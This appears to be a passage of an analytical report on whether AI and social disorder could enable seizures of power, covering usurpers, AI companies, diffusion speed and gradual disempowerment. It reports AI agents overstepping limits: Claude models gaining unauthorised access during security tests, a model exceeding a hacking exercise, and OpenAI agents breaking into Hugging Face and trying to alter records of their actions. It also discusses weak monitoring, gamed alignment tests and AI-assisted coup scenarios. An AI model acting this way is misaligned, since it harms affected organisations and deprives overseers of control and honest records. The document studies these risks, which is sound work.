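Forethought recommends that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, that armies should buy their systems from several independent suppliers, and that autonomous weapons should have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. These rules are sensible, but a sitting leader is the person best placed to suspend them in a crisis. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but still expects them to help, partly because other powerful people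 would be worse off without them and might resist their removal.

Its other reason is that many would-be usurpers may be opportunists, who act only when a chance appears. If so, barriers that remove easy chances could prevent most attempts, even if they would not stop someone determined. Hitler was clearly not this kind of opportunist, since he tried to seize power in 1923 and kept trying for the next ten years.

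Nobody knows what share of powerful people are opportunists, and we can't learn it from the historical record, because an opportunist who never gets a chance looks the same as a loyal official. If many are, disorder is more worrying, because a country could be peaceful for decades and then face several attempts in one bad year, whereas determined plotters would make attempts in good years too.

### Heads of AI companies

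The head of an AI company starts with much less. A chief executive has no army and no legal authority over anyone outside the company, and a working government can shut the business down. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two best models the same evening the Commerce Department restricted them.

A company head would benefit more from disorder than a president would. If two people claimed to be president, a company might not know whose directive to follow, or might choose the claimant who offered better terms. A government short of competent officials might also depend too heavily on a company's systems to risk a quarrel with the company.

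Forethought describes a more extreme case, in which a company automates its own research, then most other work, and builds factories and robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones. This would not require prior disorder, but it would require a near-monopoly on advanced AI and robots far better than any that exist.

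Rose Hadshar thinks a quieter route is more likely. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said she expects the organisations with the best AI to rely less on robot armies than on turning public opinion against their opponents and making deals that give others something they want so that they stop objecting. Elections might continue while a few companies and officials settled the important questions. Nobody would have to break the law at any particular moment, so this route overlaps with gradual disempowerment. A period of disorder would speed it up but isn't necessary.

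Outsiders can't easily judge how close any company is to automating its own research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that this and several other items were ordinary business. If the figure is right, people still lead about three-quarters of the tasks, so plenty of employees could notice something wrong and object.

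The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and saw extensive private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate commercial reason, and an outside group did at least see the evidence. But legislators and rival companies did not, and they are among those who would have to react if one company pulled far ahead.

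### AI systems acting against their developers' wishes

AI systems have already done things their developers did not want, though on a far smaller scale than seizing a state. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The error was a small example of an opening, because it gave the models a chance they did not normally have.

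The other well-known case of 2026 involved standing access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 an internet connection for a hacking exercise, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default. In all these cases, the developers' usual safeguards against hacking were off and the model had a hacking task to complete, which is very different from having the goal of running a country.

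None of this needed disorder, but disorder would probably make such incidents more common and harder to spot. Tired or hurried staff make more configuration errors and check fewer records. Even in ordinary conditions, Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January that the company found only in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, more than any human team could have read, and the search found no other case as serious. A company might not have the time or computing power for such a search during a war or a financial collapse.

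A much more capable system might do real damage with an opening of this kind, so it matters how capable today's systems are. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has severe hidden misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If one did, the report calls it only "somewhat likely" that Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company raised its overall rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

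In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not credit Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

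The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but removed nothing, which makes the criticism more credible. If limited capability is the main protection, it weakens as models become more capable, so the July verdict is weak evidence about the models of 2028.

A second review suggests that the margin may already be narrowing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would not enable a model to seize power, but better models might arrive sooner as a result.

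*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for telling whether an AI system might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. The best available judgement is therefore that current models pose a low risk, but no one can yet measure that risk reliably.

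### Why the defenders might not act together

Almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, so one would expect almost everyone to resist. Hadshar accepts that this is the strongest objection to her view, but in the interview with Qureshi she gives several reasons why resistance might fail.

Speed is one factor. Courts, elections and legislatures developed over centuries to restrain people who worked at human speed and needed many helpers. If a company or ministry could do a year's planning in a week with AI, a six-month inquiry would be examining a situation that no longer existed. Speed matters more for a series of deals and appointments that each look minor than for an open attack on parliament, since South Korea's legislators needed only about three hours to respond to one.

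Confusion is another. By default, outsiders see little of what the best AI can do, who has the computing power, or what companies and officials have agreed in private. Ordinary corruption and a permanent shift of power may look the same for a long time. Hadshar also expects change to become so fast that journalists and judges will need AI just to decide what deserves their attention, and that AI may come from the companies they are supposed to watch. During a coup, most officers wait to see who is winning. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on a single AI adviser, and someone who controlled it could have it tell every officer at once that the coup had already won.

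War, unemployment and arguments about whether AI systems can suffer would also distract the public. This distraction is the most direct link between disorder and failed resistance, because the upheaval that creates an opportunity to seize power also gives people urgent reasons to focus on other things.

Finally, a usurper might buy people off. If AI produces enormous returns on capital, many wealthy and influential people could become much richer while losing their political influence, and they might accept that trade. Hadshar imagines voters similarly electing whichever candidate offers the most generous payments.

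The last reason looks weaker than the others because the promises would be hard to believe, like the promise of lasting tax cuts in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. A ruler who needs investors' support this year will not need it once AI systems run the economy. Shrewd investors would resist early, though people often take the money and put off thinking about the risk.

There is some evidence of defenders reacting in time. As Cotra notes, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026, and researchers and industry leaders began calling for a slower pace. But the companies were responding to embarrassing faults in their own products. Acting together against a president or a rival chief executive would be much harder.

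Hadshar also says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its level in late 2025. Her reasons concern a future in which AI can do most work, so they should apply less to a crisis next year.

### How disorder hampers the usurper

Most of these arguments are only about how disorder affects the defenders. The plotters have to operate in the same disorder, and if it weakens both sides equally, it may not change the plotters' chance of success. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that this chance equals the plotters' share of the two sides' combined strength.

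| Effect of disorder | Plotters' strength | Defenders' strength | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Halves the defenders' strength | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Halves both | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Halves the plotters' strength | 5 | 90 | 5% |

AI is unusually vulnerable to some kinds of disorder. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of new chips, although installed chips would keep working for years. A long power failure would do more immediate damage, because a data centre, unlike a rifle, needs electricity and would shut down once its backup fuel ran out. Data centres also need technicians, spare parts and cooling, and some of their staff would stay at home if there was fighting in the streets.

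Money is also a constraint, particularly for companies. Calvin's list, as Mowshowitz reports it, includes deals by Anthropic for $500 billion of computing power. A company with commitments that large needs investors, customers and functioning banks, so a financial crash might ruin it while weakening the government only a little.

Different kinds of disorder would therefore help different people. A constitutional dispute or a wave of unemployment leaves power stations and chip factories running, so it could weaken the defenders without weakening a usurper who relies on AI. A major war or a collapse of the grid would hurt the usurper too, perhaps more than it hurt an army with rifles and radios. A stolen election is probably more useful to someone with powerful AI than a ruined economy, though much writing about AI and upheaval doesn't distinguish between these kinds of disorder.

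Disorder also puts security services on alert. Two weeks after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, about 25,000 National Guard troops protected Washington for the presidential inauguration, making the city much better defended than in a normal January. The chance to exploit disorder can therefore pass quickly, sometimes because the first attempt leads to security measures that stop anyone else from trying. A leader in office has less to fear from these measures, because he or she commands the extra troops, provided they obey.

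A usurper's rivals will have AI too. A president's opponents in parliament could use it to analyse emergency decrees overnight, and other AI companies could help a government defend its networks. As long as several developers have models of similar strength, no usurper can count on being the only one with expert advice. This protection depends on who gets the best systems first. Hadshar wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists, not only the executive, to have access to the most advanced AI. In the United States, the White House influences which customers get early access to the strongest models, and it won't publish the list.

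Someone who seizes power must then govern. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz took Berlin in a coup, and Germany's elected government fled. Senior officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. The coup failed partly because of a general strike, which stopped the trains and cut off gas and electricity in the capital. Kapp gave up after about four days, while his soldiers still held the government buildings.

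Myanmar is a less comforting example. After the army seized power in February 2021, large numbers of doctors, teachers, bank clerks and railway workers stopped work in protest. The economy shrank sharply, and the army lost control of much of the country in the civil war that followed. The refusal to work made the country very hard to govern, but the generals were willing to rule it badly and were still in power four years later.

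### If the staff can be replaced

AI would weaken some of these limits much sooner than others. Kapp's trouble with the ministries and the central bank came from office workers, and AI is best at office work. A future Kapp with capable AI systems and access to the bank's computers might be able to pay his soldiers, answer letters and issue permits even if every official stayed at home. Unlike Cortés and Pizarro, he would also not need to keep human allies happy for long.

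Trains, power lines and gas pipes would still need people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1, but it also says they need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks. Until then, the workers who keep the electricity on have leverage over any ruler who depends on AI. Their leverage might even grow, because a blackout would stop the AI-dependent administration as well as the trams.

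Soldiers fall somewhere in between. Drones can already do some of their work, but holding a city means searching buildings, guarding prisoners and standing at crossroads for weeks. A usurper who still needs thousands of people for this has to worry about whether they will obey an order to fire on a crowd.

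## Will AI change society slowly enough for institutions to adapt?

How soon a usurper could do without officials and soldiers depends partly on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use after it has been invented and developed into products. Diffusion also determines how long courts, armies and legislatures have to prepare. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades even if AI itself improves quickly. Others expect AI to speed up its own development so much that decades of change happen within a few years.

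### Four stages, each with a speed limit

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. They divide the process into four stages. In a World Bank talk on the essay, Narayanan gave examples of each stage and of what slows it down.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
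| Invention | Large language models, the technology behind chatbots | Researchers crowd into the same few approaches |
| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Models are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each customer | Companies, laws and habits have to change |

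AI models can pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan points out, a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. If a model writes nine sound legal arguments and bases the tenth on a nonexistent case, a lawyer has to check all ten, which uses up much of the time saved.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people. One of the essay's examples, which Prospect also discusses, is software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used one such program, but in a test by University of Michigan researchers, it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new software for a long time before relying on it.

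Slow adoption can also hold back invention. A self-driving car learns to handle rare events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, partly by encountering them on the road. But a company can't safely put thousands of cars on the road until they can handle such events, so the technology took decades. Narayanan expects the same problem to affect AI more widely, because models have already learned most of what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing.

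In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan called adaptation the most time-consuming stage, because whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to change. The usual example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to the machines. Owners packed the machines close to the shaft, often on several floors. Many early adopters of electricity just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest, but this often required a new building and people who knew how to run it.

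Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Better motors would not have helped much, because the main obstacle was that factories were built around the shafts and belts that carried power from a central engine. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves their jobs unchanged may be making the same mistake as the factory owners who kept their shafts and belts.

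People have to learn what an AI tool is good for, even though AI doesn't need new buildings and a developer can release a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they argue that "deployment is not diffusion", though they accept that instant access probably makes diffusion slightly faster. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, 7 percent of its paying users and fewer than 1 percent of its free users chose one on a typical day.

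That example also supports the case for faster change. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically determines when to use thinking, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. A better product had quickly removed a limit that had lasted almost a year. Limits at the adaptation stage are harder to remove this way, because a product update can't change a hospital's legal liability.

The record of past forecasts also supports the gradualists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the number of radiologists growing for decades. In 2021 Kokotajlo, whose essay on the conquistadors started the debate about disorder, forecast what the world would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but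 say that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point.

If the gradualists are right, the argument from disorder is much weaker. Job losses would come over decades, and institutions would learn from early failures what to guard against. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that AI does good or harm when people use it, so society has many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects. They also think that most limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. For example, a model that could redesign its own software would still need a permit to build a power station.

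### The updated position of November 2026

When Kapoor and Narayanan, now joined by Rishi Bommasani, launched a research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, they restated their view that the speed of human and organisational change matters more than progress in capabilities. But they now put much more weight on two things that the earlier work played down.

One is AI that improves AI. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had barely discussed this because it would not remove the outside limits. They thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it, but admitted in a footnote that if it happened, their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong. In 2026, they and Bommasani wrote that they take the possibility seriously, and the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards it. They also expect capabilities to keep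 improving quickly.

They remain sceptical that the improvement is general. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, such as writing a program that runs, but they see a widening gap between its performance on these and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out research projects from start to finish, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

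The other change is about institutions. Narayanan's World Bank slides summed up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track", but the 2026 statement calls for "dramatic institutional change".

Kapoor and colleagues use drug development to illustrate the reforms they want. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years, so they ask whether regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe. This is in some tension with their forecast, because every successful reform of this kind removes one of the obstacles that were supposed to slow AI down. They would probably answer that a society able to reform its drug regulator is also better able to handle shocks.

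Their main defence against those shocks is *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, which they consider the most neglected part of AI safety. In his slides, Narayanan gives a free press and fair labour markets as examples. He also warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in governments and companies. This matters for seizures of power because locking the best AI inside one official project might keep it away from terrorists, but would also give the project's head the exclusive access that Forethought fears.

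The updated view is less reassuring than the original, although both forecast slow diffusion. Slow diffusion gives institutions time to adapt, but they may not use it. The guide notes that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

### Decades of change in a few years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the opposite forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that once AI does most research, it could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. To show the political consequences, they ask readers to imagine the last hundred years of discoveries happening in a decade. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. At ten times the speed, governments would have had about eight months between the two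 instead of six and a half years.

If society changed ten times faster than usual, voters who chose a president every four years would see 40 years' worth of ordinary change between elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that governments should prepare before the acceleration starts, because they will have little chance to once it is under way.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how AI might start to speed up AI progress so dramatically that advances which would have taken years take months or less. The 22 researchers who wrote it, including Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, call this an *intelligence explosion*.

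Suppose AI systems become as good at AI research as the best people. The chips a single leading company already owns could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs today. These systems would find better algorithms and training methods, which would produce better systems, and the company could use those almost at once, without waiting for a new chip factory.

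Chan and colleagues describe four things that could stop this process:

- **Diminishing returns.** Researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.
- **Computing power and data.** Researchers need chips for experiments and data for training, and may run short of either.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** One step that only people can do might hold up all the others.
- **Slow processes.** A single training run can take three months or more.

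Economists use a number, r, to describe whether growing research effort outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If AI did all the research, progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Historical data from three branches of AI give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

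The limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone could not happen if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest models, and nobody knows whether it does. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this. They also have little evidence about the tasks that resist automation, which Kapoor and colleagues consider the most important obstacle.

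Chan and colleagues argue that political checks on power depend on rough equality. Courts, rival parties and foreign states can restrain an actor only while that actor can't vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre them. They worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that people with secret access to the best AI systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. A remedy can also be slower than the threat. AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

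Hinton's forecast about radiologists is only a limited reason for caution here. He was wrong about how soon hospitals would change, but an intelligence explosion would begin inside a few companies that write their own software, set their own rules and badly want to automate the work.

### How close is AI research to speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more on it than Claude Opus 4.7.

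The calculation follows a loop:

1. AI companies have roughly tripled their research effort each year, and their algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so that they need only a third of the computing power for the same result. If this pattern holds, tripling efficiency again will take another tripling of research effort.
2. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points.
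3. For AI to keep the loop going without extra people or chips, those 7 points must be enough to triple research effort. This takes a gain of about 15 percent per point.

In symbols, let g be the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e (2.72), and the return to research is about 1. Acceleration sustains itself when

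1 × g × 6.5 > 1, or g > 0.15.

To estimate g, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. At that rate, a 7-point improvement multiplies research effort by about 1.9, well short of the tripling the loop needs.

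Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Another survey of technical workers, by METR, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments still need chips. The 9 percent figure is therefore a high estimate of the average since early 2025.

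However, it is only an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The table shows what difference this could make.

| Total gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point if spread evenly | Gain per point if it all came in the last 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4% | 9% |
| Fourfold | 9% | 19% |

Research would already be past the 15 percent threshold only if the workers' highest estimate were right and the gains had come late. The threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to between 8 and 13 percent if the return to research were between 1.2 and 1.9, the range that Chan and colleagues report for r. This comparison is rough because the two papers don't measure research effort in exactly the same way, but it shows that the gap between 9 and 15 percent supports only weak conclusions.

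Other evidence suggests the gap is closing. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure can be converted into a gain per point. Outsiders can't settle the question using METR's October assessment of Anthropic, because most of the assessment's best evidence remains private.

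AI can also improve very quickly without passing the threshold, because companies are still adding people and chips. And if research does pass it, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may speed up only some parts of the work, and that some of those parts can only improve so much. A program that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can only get twice as fast. The acceleration could therefore be brief, ending when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck.

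Forecasters disagree about how likely a large acceleration is. In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Clark put the chance at 60 percent that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark works for a company that is trying to build such a system, which gives him better information and a reason to be optimistic. His forecast is also about a different event, since a system could build its successor without making progress three times faster.

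### What AI can do and how much people use it

Outside the AI companies, the effects look far smaller. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI*. As Cunningham and colleagues report, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the following three years. If output grows less than productivity, firms need slightly fewer workers, but the drop would hardly show up in the unemployment figures.

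This differs from experiments, in which AI helps a great deal, mainly because the tasks tested take up little of the working day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that most experiments in real workplaces find that AI makes people 15 to 30 percent more productive at particular tasks, and that controlled studies usually find gains of 20 to 60 percent. According to Narayanan's slides, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. If AI makes those hours 25 percent more productive, productivity across the whole economy rises by 0.1 to 0.9 percent, which few executives would notice.

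The slides date from 2025, so the share of hours has probably risen. The executives were also describing the previous three years, and for most of that time AI agents could do little by themselves. The survey is good evidence that AI has spread slowly so far, but not that it will continue to.

Governments also adapt slowly, and they include many of the institutions that would have to resist a seizure of power. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) presents a survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the EU. In Britain, the share using generative AI rose from 22 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in March 2025, but workers seem to be taking up the tools at their own discretion, with little adaptation by their institutions. Past reforms give little reason to expect quick productivity gains. The productivity of British public services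 grew by only 0.2 percent a year between 1997 and 2019, despite two decades of programmes to digitise them.

Uneven adoption is a problem for the gradualist argument. Slow diffusion protects society if it delays the people who would cause disorder more than the people who would stop them. If a court takes ten years to learn how to use AI and a hacking group takes ten weeks, the average speed of diffusion is a poor measure of how well society is protected.

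In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life". He compares the change to the industrial revolution in scale but thinks it could take a century, because society resists change more than it did in the past. The anger over data centres fits that view. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". At the end of 2026, their prediction is about right for most people's daily lives, but not for engineers' work at Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

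A slow start is also consistent with the opposing forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that AI isn't a normal technology just because its impact is gradual at first. The year before an intelligence explosion might have the same survey results from firms and the same low unemployment as a year with no explosion ahead.

### Could a few fast domains be enough?

The two sides agree on a good deal. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to grow quickly. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation may slow change in the wider economy, and that AI could become superhuman in hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think acceleration is more likely in narrow, easily checked work than in all work at once. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether rapid progress in a few domains,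 such as software, cyber operations and AI research itself, could destabilise politics while most of the economy barely changed.

Unemployment among software developers and testers probably couldn't create the disorder that seizures of power depend on. About 1.9 million Americans do this work. If half of them lost their jobs within two years, that would be about 40,000 people a month, an eighth of the rate in the fast job-loss scenario described earlier, and the unemployment rate would rise by roughly half a percentage point. Those workers would suffer, and the effects would be noticeable in San Francisco, but Spain and Greece went through far larger rises in unemployment without a coup.

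Cyber operations are a more plausible route, because an attack can affect people who have never adopted AI. In 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information and tried to alter the records of their actions. No customer had bought these agents and no industry had reorganised around them, so the incident did not depend on adoption and adaptation, the stages where Narayanan and Kapoor find the firmest speed limits.

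Gradualists can reply that one break-in is far from being a political crisis, and that defenders can use AI too. Chan and colleagues agree that defense may be able to keep up with attack in largely digital domains. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 partly support this, since they caused a great deal of trouble but didn't stop any government from working.

The disagreement matters most for AI research. If one company's research suddenly became ten times faster, the company could gain a large advantage over its rivals and regulators before any bank or hospital had changed how it worked. But it would still have to turn that advantage into control over people. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, rivals would soon have something similar, so the company would need a large lead that it could use quickly.

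The limits that gradualists expect to slow AI adoption are also weakest during the kind of disorder that seizures of power depend on. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because patients can sue and regulators can refuse permission. A general or a president at war can order adoption, and the people who would normally object have a strong reason to keep quiet. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and more than a million in 2024. Most of the evidence for slow diffusion comes from peacetime economies, so it is little help in predicting how quickly a frightened government would hand work to AI.

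The gradualists have the stronger argument so far about the wider economy, so mass unemployment is the least likely of the routes to disorder in the next few years. Their argument is much weaker for armies, intelligence agencies and AI companies, which can change how they work without waiting for anyone else.

Even there, the gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones could protect a state. A hacker's AI can try thousands of ways into a network and detect immediately when one works, but a plotter gets a single attempt and has no reliable way to know in advance which generals will obey. If the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe persists, AI may make it much easier to shut down a capital's telephones than to predict what the garrison will do.

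## Would slower change remove the danger?

A slower AI transition would also last longer, and each extra year gives someone another chance to seize power. People who expect AI to change society slowly tend to find the slow pace reassuring, and many who expect sudden change would like to slow it down, but both groups assume that slower means safer.

### A small risk for a long time

A slower transition could carry more total risk even if each year were safer, because the danger would last longer. Suppose a fast transition takes three years, with a 2 percent risk of a successful seizure of power in each. The total risk is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 5.9 percent. If a slow transition takes 20 years, with a risk of 0.5 percent a year, the total is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 percent.

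These numbers are invented, and the comparison makes the fast transition look safer by leaving out any risk that remains afterward. If a risk of 0.25 percent a year remained after the fast transition, the total over the same 20 years would be 9.8 percent, slightly higher than for the slow one.

It matters more whether institutions learn. The table adds a slow transition in which they do, and another in which they get worse.

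| Invented transition | Risk in first year | Risk in last year | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, constant risk | 2% | 2% | 5.9% |
| 20 years, constant risk | 0.5% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 20 years, risk falls by a tenth each year | 0.5% | 0.07% | 4.3% |
| 20 years, risk rises by a twentieth each year | 0.5% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

With these starting figures, the slow transition is safer than the three-year one if its risk falls by about 6 percent a year. That rate is modest, but institutions would have to sustain it for two decades while AI became more capable.

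The absence of seizures would not show whether the risk was falling. A country with a constant risk of 0.5 percent a year has a 90 percent chance of going 20 years without a seizure, and if its risk instead fell by a tenth each year, the chance would be 96 percent. Better evidence would come from events that happen often enough to count. For example, an army could hold a yearly exercise in which two people claim to be president, and record how long commanders, judges and the operators of its AI systems take to agree on whose orders are valid. If that time shrank even as the army handed more work to AI, the risk would probably be falling. Other good signs would be emergency powers ending on schedule, or programmers starting to fix software flaws as fast as AI finds them. New laws are weaker evidence because they can take years to come into effect, as with the EU's rules on hiring software.

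### Losing power without a crisis

The risk could also rise in a peaceful and prosperous country. The best-known argument for this comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025). The paper argues that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and companies need them. A government needs workers who pay taxes, officials who run its offices and soldiers who follow its orders, so it can't neglect all of them for long without harming itself. In the United States, income and payroll taxes bring in about four-fifths of federal revenue.

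AI could remove this need without anyone intending it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might begin even if AI systems only follow instructions. A financial firm's AI trades better than its human rivals, and a politician wins an election with the help of AI advisers. The firm and the politician gain power, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price falls. Officials find they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them.

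As work moves to AI, people lose the leverage that came with it. Strikes do less damage, and the government collects more tax from AI owners and less from wages. Losses in one area then spread to others, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence laws and culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry's influence on politics, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). They think the loss of leverage could eventually become irreversible, and they count that as an existential catastrophe even if people survive.

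None of this requires institutional disorder. It isn't an opening either, because an opening passes and this loss of leverage would last.

A slower transition could still make a later seizure easier. In the earlier worked example, a group planning a coup expected to lose 30 from the turmoil, and an attempt was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 53 percent. If AI kept offices and factories running through a coup, the loss might be only 5, and the threshold would fall to 37 percent. The recession in that example lowered the threshold only to 47 percent, and only while it lasted. The kind of resistance that defeated Kapp in 1920 would be weaker too, and a country could lose that defence over 20 quiet years without anyone noticing until somebody attempted a coup.

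### The comparison with oil states

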